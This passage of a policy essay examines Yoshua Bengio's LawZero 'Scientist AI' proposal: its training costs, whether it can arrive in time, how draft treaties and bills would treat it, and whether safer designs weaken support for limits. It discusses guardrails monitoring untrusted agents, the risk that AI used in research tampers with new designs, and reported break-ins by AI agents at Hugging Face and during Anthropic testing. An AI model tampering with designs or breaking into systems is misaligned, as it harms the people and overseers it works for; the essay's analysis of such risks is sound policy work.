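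That makes about $250 million in all, but a frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions. Sixteen H100 chips would take about two years, or 280,000 chip-hours, to perform 10²⁴ operations. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $560,000. The largest models of 2026 probably took around 10²⁷ operations to train, a thousand times as many, so the final training run for one of them would cost about $560 million. Developers also have to pay for researchers, experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run.

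The leading companies work on a much larger scale. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion in data centers over four years. At that rate they would spend LawZero's $250 million in less than a day, though much of the computing power would serve customers rather than train models.

### Will it arrive too late?

Bengio says LawZero can address the cost problem by reusing what others have built. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of neural network and the same basic training algorithm as current models. LawZero could also adopt later improvements by others, such as better memory.

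Falling costs also help latecomers. If algorithms keep improving at their historical rate, a final training run that costs $560 million today would cost about $62 million in two years. LawZero could then afford to match today's best models, if it knew the better algorithms and its own method were equally efficient.

By then the best models would have become more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI's help with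 research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Suppose LawZero needs two years to match today's frontier. At the old rate, companies would by then be two years ahead. At Anthropic's estimated rate, they would have made progress that used to take four years, or 2.6 to 6 years across METR's range. These figures come from benchmark scores, whose link to messier work is uncertain. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the old rate. Still, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

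LawZero can freely use published methods, but it can't count on learning the ones that make the leading models better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other AI developers, which include LawZero.

LawZero could use AI to speed up its own research, but Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is that they stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI. He may mainly mean fully automated research, in which case ordinary help with code would be acceptable. But the more work LawZero gave to today's models, the harder it would be to rule out that one of them had tampered with the new design.

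Critics conclude that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio replied to Wiblin that, with so much at stake, it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. His argument is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't address whether the work will finish in time.

The guardrail has a better chance of being ready, because it would be useful as soon as it could judge the actions of existing agents, and LawZero wouldn't have to build a complete rival to them. Besides its retrained prototype, LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If LawZero's models were more honest and no less capable, companies would have a reason to pay for a larger test. The guardrail would still have to improve along with the agents it monitors, since it can't block a harmful plan it doesn't understand.

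### Why one company won't switch alone

Even if a safer design worked, a company would have to risk its place in the market to adopt it. Wiblin suggested that a leading company would hesitate to put 20% of its staff on Scientist AI, because it would fall behind its main competitor if the project failed. Bengio thinks that the companies have the money for such work, but that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the method they already use. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off.

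Suppose two companies share a market worth 10. If both use the same method, they get 5 each, but if only one switches to a safer, slower design, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. Each company that keeps the present method also raises the risk of a catastrophe, and both companies' managers count each increase as a loss of 3.

| | B keeps the present method | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the present method** | A gets −1, B gets −1 | A gets 6, B gets −2 |
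| **A switches** | A gets −2, B gets 6 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B switches, A does better by keeping the present method, which gives it 6 rather than 5. If B keeps the present method, A still does better by keeping it, with −1 rather than −2. B faces the same choice, so both keep the present method and get −1, although each would have got 5 if both had switched.

Whatever its competitor does, a company that keeps the present method gains 4 in sales and loses 3 to added risk. If managers counted the risk as more than 4, each company would switch even if the other didn't. The dilemma therefore affects people who take the danger seriously but still value the lead more. It would also disappear if using Scientist AI didn't put a company at a disadvantage. Bengio expects it to reason better than current models, because a system that learns what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations.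 But a company in a close race would rather its competitor paid for the experiment needed to test this.

A company that is already behind has less to risk. Wiblin asked whether such a company might bet on Scientist AI in the hope of leaping ahead, and Bengio called that plausible, though neither named a candidate. Bengio has more hope for governments. He thinks countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia, together with the EU, could overtake the leading companies by specializing in safety. Canada and Germany's grant is a first step, but it is tiny compared with what those companies plan to spend.

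The companies can escape the dilemma without stopping work. In the example, any penalty greater than 1 for using the present method would make switching the better choice for both. So as long as a safer design reduces their sales, companies need some binding limit to get them to adopt it, but a halt is necessary only if the design can't be ready in time without one.

### Scientist AI under MIRI's draft treaty

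A halt would give LawZero time, but it might stop LawZero from building its system. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, restricts training runs according to their size and also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI. It has no general exemption for designs their inventors consider safe.

| Version of Scientist AI | Operations | Chip time at $2 an hour | Under the draft |
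|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch | Under 10²² | Under $5,600 | No approval needed for the training, but the research rules apply |
| Larger model trained from scratch | 10²² to 10²⁴ | $5,600 to $560,000 | Only with approval, under inspection and with approved methods |
| Existing model, retrained | Up to 10²³ more | Up to $56,000 | Within the limit on further training, but the research rules apply |
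| Frontier-scale model | About 10²⁷ | About $560 million | Forbidden |

A frontier-scale Scientist AI would exceed the main limit a thousandfold. Even a run of 10²³ operations might not get approval, because inspectors would treat any method not on the approved list as evidence of forbidden research. Bengio's training objective is new, so the governments running the agreement would have to add it to the list.

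They would want evidence first, and LawZero might have trouble collecting it. The research restrictions apply even to small experiments, and they could cover work on Scientist AI if it reasons better than today's models. Better reasoning is Bengio's best argument for persuading companies, but it could also lead regulators to restrict his work. Scher and colleagues would exempt AI for particular uses, but a Predictor that answers questions about anything doesn't fit that exemption.

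If regulators did approve the method, LawZero's $250 million would cover the chip time for about 450 training runs at the 10²⁴ limit, so money would no longer be its main problem. LawZero could compare many versions of the design, test whether their probabilities are accurate and search for dangerous Predictors. These tests would be useful for checking the theory's premises, but they couldn't show whether a much more capable version would stay safe.

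Better algorithms might eventually bring a model as capable as today's best under the limit. This would take a little over six years at the historical rate of improvement, or about 26 if restrictions on research slowed improvement to a factor of 1.3 a year. If the governments lowered the limit as algorithms improved, a model that capable might never come under it.

So the draft would probably let LawZero study its design but would prevent it from building the system it wants. That could change when governments began to lift the restrictions, since Scher and colleagues expect a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. Governments could also allow such a project from the start by setting a higher limit for one approved design. They would then need a way to ensure that the project built only that design and that nobody turned it into something else.

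### Banning what a system could become

A limit on computing operations is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector only has to find out how many chips ran and for how long, whereas enforcing a rule that favors safer systems requires examining the systems themselves.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). It has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, as including any system that matches people across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. Violators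 could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors describe today's models as able to do both. By that description, the ban would cover products that people already use.

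Those two traits concern what a system can do, so the lack of goals in Bengio's design wouldn't count in its favor. A very capable Predictor could greatly speed up AI research if scientists asked it which of a thousand experiments was most likely to work. To work as a guardrail, it would also need to understand hacking, because it couldn't stop an agent from breaking into a computer unless it could predict that a series of commands would let the agent in. Under the summary's proposal, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as unauthorized cyberattacks. If that meant removing the Predictor's knowledge of hacking, it would be a less effective guardrail.

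An inspector could look for the first trait by giving a system AI research problems, but a poor result might only mean that the testers had used it badly. The question is hard to answer even with the unusual access METR had at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said only that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Under the bill, a similar judgment could decide whether a developer had committed a crime.

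A legal system could also become illegal without any change to its network. If a customer found a way to combine a thousand copies into a useful research team, the developer's system would have a banned trait. The phrase about easy modification is meant to cover such cases, but it's hard to say what it would exclude. A superhuman Scientist AI would almost certainly be illegal while the ban lasted, even if there was strong evidence that it was safe.

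Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority for the next Congress. Such a bill could still allow a Predictor that scientists used for medicine or physics. Its sponsors would first have to define "recursive self-improvement", which the full bill mentions once and never defines, according to Reason.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

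In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes to bar AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People could still build systems that lack at least one of the three. For example, a self-driving car acts by itself but only drives, and a program that predicts protein shapes is very good at one task and takes no actions.

This rule would restrict Scientist AI much less than the American bill would. The Predictor is meant to be general and highly intelligent, but it isn't autonomous, so it would be legal. If someone connected it to software that chose and carried out plans, the combination would have all three properties and be illegal. The agentic version that Bengio now describes as his next step would therefore also be illegal once it was capable enough, unless the rule made an exception for agents with a reliable guardrail.

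To tell the two products apart, an inspector would have to look at how people used the network, because both products could contain the same one. That would include checking which tools could act on the network's answers, what those tools were allowed to do, and whether a person approved each action. Usage records would help, since a doctor might ask the Predictor twenty questions in a day, while a planning program might send it a million in an hour.

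Human approval is easy to fake or reduce to a formality. If hospital software used the Predictor to reschedule 500 operations an hour and a clerk had to approve each change, the clerk would have about seven seconds for each one, so in practice the software would make the decisions. Regulators could require enough time for a real review, but customers would lose much of the speed they were paying for.

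A programmer could turn the permitted system into the forbidden one with little work and no new training run. Aguirre's rule could still be enforceable if the network stayed in a few data centers, where its owner could limit each customer's questions and inspectors could read the records. If the owner released the network for anyone to download, enforcing the rule would require monitoring the computers that ran it.

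### Proof before training

Bengio's licensing plan, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, wouldn't have to favor any design by name. A developer could apply to train an ordinary agent or a Scientist AI, and the design would matter only if it made the safety case more convincing.

The liability insurance that Bengio wants would give a private insurer a reason to check that case too. This should work for ordinary accidents, such as a guardrail failing to stop an agent from damaging a bank's records. It works badly for the worst outcomes, because no insurer has enough money to cover a global catastrophe and nobody could collect after human extinction.

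Once a regulator had licensed a design, inspectors would have to check that the developer followed it. They can't reliably tell from a finished network whether training ever rewarded it for the effects of its answers. But they could require the developer to save a copy of the network at regular intervals during training, along with the data and code used between copies. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training on their own chips and check that the results match the saved copies.

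Suppose the developer divides a training run into 1,000 steps and secretly rewards influence in ten of them. If inspectors repeat 100 steps chosen at random, they have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. Repeating 300 steps would raise that to about 97% but use 30% of the original run's computing power, which for a frontier-scale model would cost around $170 million in chip time.

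Inspectors would still miss some kinds of cheating. If the developer had recorded a false claim as a verified fact, inspectors who repeated its work would repeat the error. A company could also train ten Predictors by the approved method and keep the one whose forecasts brought in the most business. Each run would appear to follow the rules, but choosing among them this way would break the rule against selecting for consequences. To catch this, inspectors would have to know about every run the company had made, which would require much the same chip monitoring as in MIRI's draft.

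A license could also require the developer to apply again before retraining the network or connecting it to new tools. That would bind a company that wanted to keep its license, but not someone who stole the network. A thief could connect it to planning software immediately, or try to train it into an ordinary reward-seeking agent. Training it for another 10²³ operations would cost about $56,000, one ten-thousandth of the cost of the original run. Regulators would therefore have to judge both the design and the developer's security before training began.

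## Does the promise of a safer design weaken the case for limits?

A design can influence politics long before anyone builds it, because a minister or an executive can cite it as soon as they hear of it. Scientist AI has no published experiments to support it, but two governments have already promised to fund it. Critics see several ways that hope for a safer design could make limits less likely.

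### A reason to carry on

In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that every safety method will have gaps and that a superintelligence would exploit them. In Hunt's view, work on safer AI is "enabling irresponsible development" because it lets people assume someone will find a solution in time. Hunt would pause frontier AI instead.

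Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist whose work Hunt relies on, agrees that no solution will be perfect but still wants the research. He told Hunt that it might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion was more likely, and Yampolskiy answered, "So you're telling me there's a chance." His reply is fair if the research does no political harm, but if it makes governments less willing to act, that harm could easily outweigh a gain of one percentage point.

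Bengio partly agrees that the promise of a safer design weakens the case for limits. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote in 2024 that when future risks are so uncertain, developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a sufficient solution. He has since admitted that he once reasoned in much the same way. He proposes regulation, since one purpose of laws is to protect the public from other people's wishful thinking.

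Some people also use safety as an argument for speed. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists arguments against slowing down, including the claim that safety work is probably most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system. If so, the best plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and stop there. But nobody knows where the danger begins, and the company that got closest would have the most to lose by stopping.

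Companies may not need the promise of a safer design as an excuse to take risks, though. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players raced in pairs and could choose an unsafe way of developing AI that was faster and paid better. They often chose it, even in the version where their private risk could reach 90%. A game is weak evidence about how executives behave, but if competition alone produces this much risk-taking, hope for a safer design may not add much to it.

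### Guardrails and the doomed climber

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail for untrusted AI agents. If the guardrail worked, companies could sell agents that customers would otherwise consider too dangerous.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a general argument against measures of this kind. It compares them to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. An early fall would break a few bones, but the chalk would help her climb higher, where a fall would kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Likewise, a safety measure that delays an AI's first serious failure may let the system become much more powerful before it fails.

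This argument depends on the fall being certain. Suppose an agent without a guardrail is sure to fail early and do 1 unit of damage, while an agent with one would fail later and do 100 units. The guardrail is a mistake if the later failure is also certain, but worth having if it reduces the chance of that failure below 1%. So the argument applies to patches on a system that is bound to fail. Bengio hopes to remove the cause of the failure, and the climber's story doesn't show that this is impossible.

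A guardrail could also prevent the small failures that alert people to the danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. In the first round, the organizers cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. These warnings persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, the organizers described how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

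If a guardrail had stopped the break-in, advocates of limits would not have their most persuasive example. Companies could still publish the attempts that a guardrail blocked, and the mandatory incident reporting that Bengio wants could require them to. But a blocked attempt would probably make less of an impression than a real break-in.

### "Safe by design" as a label

*Beware safety-washing* defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company prioritizes safety. One reader pointed out that anyone can check a company's carbon emissions, but it is very hard to show objectively that an AI company is doing safety wrong. The reader worried that people would use the term to attack anyone whose approach they disliked.

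In an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls frontier models "unsafe-by-design". He objects to attempts to program safety into the model, because more reliable software doesn't necessarily make the system around it safer. The same objection applies to Scientist AI, because a customer could build a dangerous agent around a Predictor that has no goals.

Governments use the label more loosely. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), an announcement about building up the two countries' own AI capacity, mentions LawZero's "safe-by-design AI systems." Canada is also the closest there is to a real test of the moral-hazard argument. According to Geist's *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026), the national AI strategy that Canada published in June 2026 had no plans for AI-specific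 regulation. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had said that the previous government "over-indexed" on regulatory plans. Three months after publishing the strategy, Canada joined Germany in promising to fund LawZero.

So a government can fund a safer design while declining to regulate frontier AI, but that doesn't mean the funding led to the lack of regulation. Solomon was already skeptical of regulation when the strategy began, and he doesn't appear to have cited LawZero as a reason to avoid regulating. When he promised to support LawZero, he said that safety research "cannot be an afterthought" (The Logic, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). When American officials and AI executives urged other countries to minimize new regulation, he answered that Canada would protect its people "on our own terms" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Solomon says Canada will stick with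 its own AI rules*).

### People and research tools

A researcher can't spend the same hours working on a design and advising a government. Irving, who wants more safety researchers to move into government, told Reed that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When the UK AI Security Institute presented its own research to foreign officials alongside work by non-profits such as METR, the officials paid more attention than they would have if the non-profits had presented alone.

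A reader of *The case for stopping AI safety research* doubts that political work would achieve much, because people commonly consider it nearly impossible to persuade the world not to build human-level AI. The reader asked for a plan to do so. Without one, moving researchers out of technical work would gain little. Irving's belief that fewer than ten people could slow development substantially partly answers this, since a few well-informed advisers might reach them. Bengio's recruitment for LawZero probably draws few people away from political work in any case, because his October letter is addressed to people inside the companies.

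Research on a safer design can also make AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that pursuing safety can bring the danger closer, and one of its examples is making models more truthful. Scientist AI is an attempt to do that. Bengio also says it could speed up science by generating hypotheses. If so, it could speed up AI research too.

The 2022 paper recommends that researchers measure how their work affects general capabilities as well as safety, and avoid work that raises both. LawZero could apply this test when it compares its small models with ordinary ones. If its models were more honest but no better at AI research, the gain would be mostly in safety. If they were also much better at AI research, regulators would have more reason to limit them.

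### What a design adds to the case for limits

People who want faster progress often say that limits would mean giving up enormous benefits. Bengio replied in 2024 that doubling human life expectancy wouldn't be worth much if it came with a risk of everyone dying. He would rather society found a cure for cancer a bit later and used the time to learn to control AI. A safer design such as Scientist AI strengthens this reply, because people could use it to look for the cure while limits held back riskier systems.

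But the design has to work well enough to be useful, and advocates of limits can answer the objection without it. Irving, for example, points out that people still have much to gain from existing models.

A safer design could also help with licensing. If regulators knew of no safe way to build a very capable system, they would have to reject every application, which would amount to a halt. A working design would let them tell companies what kind of evidence would be enough to get a license.

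Most Americans already seem to favor a condition of this sort. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 82% of 1,007 likely voters polled wanted companies to hold off on building AI smarter than people until they have shown that they can control it. In the same poll, 86% agreed with a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with agreement ranging from 83% among Republicans to 88% among Democrats. For voters who think this way, a safer design is no reason to drop the limit, since the limit requires one. The danger is that a company will claim, on weak evidence, to have met the condition.

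The 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes a prohibition that ends when scientists agree on a safe method, so someone also needs to look for that method. Bengio wrote in 2024 that if the world could coordinate perfectly, solving the control problem wouldn't be absolutely necessary, because everyone could simply avoid dangerous experiments. He thinks such coordination is unrealistic, so he wants work on both control and limits. If Hunt is right that no solution exists, honest science would never meet the condition for lifting the prohibition, and little would be lost by searching as long as the prohibition held.

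### What companies and officials have argued

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) provides the best evidence that companies use safety work against binding rules. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating AI risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. The following year, in a letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, Amodei called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He also saw benefits in pushing companies to develop the science, so he wasn't rejecting government involvement altogether.

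Yew and Judge see a circular argument. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but too new to write into law. Governments then put their effort into improving the evaluations, and the voluntary system continues. They argue that judging the methods by their stated purpose misses this effect on regulation, though they don't claim that the methods protect no one.

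Officials can also overstate what the methods achieve. Yew and Judge mention European Parliament documents that say Constitutional AI "ensures" an AI follows its rules. Constitutional AI is an Anthropic technique in which AI systems check other systems against written principles. It doesn't ensure good behavior, as the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing showed.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) rejects a related suspicion, that companies warn about catastrophe to promote their products or shut out competitors. He says the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He is probably right that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere executive can still prefer voluntary rules, so this doesn't answer Yew and Judge.

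All of these cases involve ordinary safety work by companies that the rules would bind. As of December 2026, no company or government appears to have cited Scientist AI, assistance games or guaranteed safe AI as a reason to reject limits. Revell (2026), in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*, mentions the more familiar objections on record, which concern innovation, competition and China. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for in September. Contrary to the moral-hazard argument, these executives called for a slowdown while their companies were working on safety.

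Designers have also used their authority to argue for limits. By 2024 Bengio was chairing an international scientific report on AI safety, with a panel drawn from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and he has since pressed the Security Council for licensing. He probably owes this access more to his earlier research than to Scientist AI, which dates only from 2025. It is also unclear how much a scientist's reputation persuades the public. In Brodeur's experiment on AI's energy use, negative messages increased support for regulation, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

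### What surveys of AI can and can't tell

No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing about a safer design makes people less willing to limit AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes the closest one. The researchers asked people to imagine that their company's best model had feelings, told some that safeguards against its suffering existed and others that they didn't, and measured support for the project. But the experiment was about AI welfare, and supporting a project isn't the same as opposing limits on AI.

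*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports another experiment, in which AI experts read short texts on safety. They rated an excerpt from Russell on alignment the most favorably. The experts' concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to rule out chance. If reading about possible solutions were reassuring, their concern should have fallen.

Surveys offer some support for the mechanism behind moral hazard. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, so a design that made AI seem less risky might reduce support. However, this is a correlation, and much of the public's support has little to do with catastrophe. Engagious found that participants backed all six policies it tested, such as incident reports and an emergency shutdown, whether or not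 they worried about catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children mobilized them most and existential risk least.

A design that prevented human extinction wouldn't protect anyone's job, and a more useful AI might threaten more jobs. News about Scientist AI should therefore do fairly little to weaken support for general regulation. It is more likely to weaken support for a halt, because the argument for a halt rests mainly on the risk of catastrophe.

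### The geoengineering experiments

Climate researchers have studied a similar worry for years. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that people who hear about it will see less need to cut emissions.

In April 2024 researchers randomly divided 2,509 Americans into four groups. One group read about cutting emissions, one read about solar geoengineering and its risks, one read both messages, and one read neither. Everyone then rated eight policies for reducing emissions, including a carbon tax. About 70% of those who read about geoengineering later recognized it as something some experts consider promising, compared with about 20% of the others.

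Reading about geoengineering didn't reduce people's support for cutting emissions. Every estimated effect was slightly positive, though all were small enough to be due to chance. Support rose by 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) among people who read both messages, with a margin of error from about −0.01 to +0.12, so a noticeable fall is unlikely. People who read about geoengineering also became less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts.

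Tests of behavior had similar results. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* describes an experiment in which 2,284 Americans could donate real money to climate charities and click on links to petitions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect on what they did or which policies they favored. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* reports a test on about 340,000 Facebook users. Their support for an environmental charity changed little except when the messengers or the wording were extreme.

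How safer AI is described matters too. In 2019 Raimi and colleagues found that support for cutting emissions fell when people read a very optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that they wouldn't have to do much more, but not when they read a more moderate one. In experimental games by Andrews and colleagues, participants making policy decisions expected others to make less effort once geoengineering was available, but the other participants showed no sign of doing so. Critics who expect the promise of safer AI to weaken support for limits may be making the same mistake.

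Geoengineering differs from Scientist AI in important ways. Spraying acid into the sky sounds alarming, so hearing about it may remind people how serious climate change is, while an honest AI that answers questions sounds reassuring. Climate scientists also present geoengineering as an addition to cutting emissions, whereas Scientist AI might replace the systems that limits would restrict. Finally, all these experiments tested ordinary people after one short message, but a few executives and officials will make most decisions about frontier AI, and they have strong financial or political reasons to prefer good news.

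### When companies act first

Experiments on voluntary environmental programs are more worrying. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies that had adopted such programs. Even fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

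This suggests that hope for a future design weakens the political case for limits less than a partial remedy that companies have already adopted does. If every company added a guardrail to its agents without changing how it trained them, officials might well conclude that the industry had dealt with the problem. They would need to check how much the companies had done. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 AI companies on the commitments the White House obtained in 2023. The average score for public reporting was 64%, with Anthropic at 100% and Apple at 14%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing information with the government.

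### How much support could advocates afford to lose?

If p is the chance that governments adopt limits that prevent a catastrophe, and r is the risk of catastrophe if they don't, the total risk is (1 − p)r. The promise of a safer design would do more harm than good if it raised this total.

Suppose optimism about a design lowers the chance of limits by d, but the design reduces the risk by a fraction e if development continues. The total becomes (1 − p + d)(1 − e)r. This is higher than before only if

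d > e(1 − p) / (1 − e).

The risk r cancels out, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still use the formula. With p at 0.5 and e at 0.2, the promise does net harm only if it lowers the chance of limits by more than 12.5 percentage points. With p at 0.2 and e at 0.3, the drop would have to exceed 34 points, which is impossible because the chance started at 20%. In general, the promise can't do net harm in this model if e is at least as large as p.

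| Chance of limits without the promise | Design cuts risk by 1% | By 5% | By 20% | By 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 points | 4.2 points | Cannot do net harm | Cannot do net harm |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 2.6 points | 12.5 points | 21.4 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 1.1 points | 5 points | 8.6 points |

The value of e should include the chance that the design never gets used. If a design has a 50% chance of being ready in time, a 25% chance of then being adopted by companies, and would prevent 40% of catastrophes, e is 5%. If the chance of limits starts at 50%, a drop of 2.6 points would cancel the benefit. In Yampolskiy's figures, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% reduces the risk of failure by about 1%, so a drop of half a point would be enough. Optimism about the design can also lower the chance of limits immediately, while the design helps only if it is finished and used.

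Opinion experiments can't measure d, because they measure changes in public support, not changes in the probability that governments will act. Also, d could be negative. If a credible design made limits easier to defend, it would reduce the risk both by being safer and by making limits more likely.

The model also treats the two remedies as separate, although companies would probably need a binding limit before they adopted a slower design. If optimism about the design prevented that limit, e would fall along with p, and a smaller loss of support could do net harm. On the other hand, the model assumes that successful limits remove all the risk for good, so it leaves out the value of having a safe design ready if a real halt ended or failed.

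It also does not account for limits that only slow development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, which arises with each gain in capability, from the danger of using existing models, which accumulates every month. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer at every level. Suppose existing models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe each month. Over 18 months, the risk would reach about 16%. If limits stretched the same progress over 36 months, it would reach about 30%, unless safety research in the extra time made the models less dangerous. Researchers would have to halve the average monthly risk to bring the total back to 16%.
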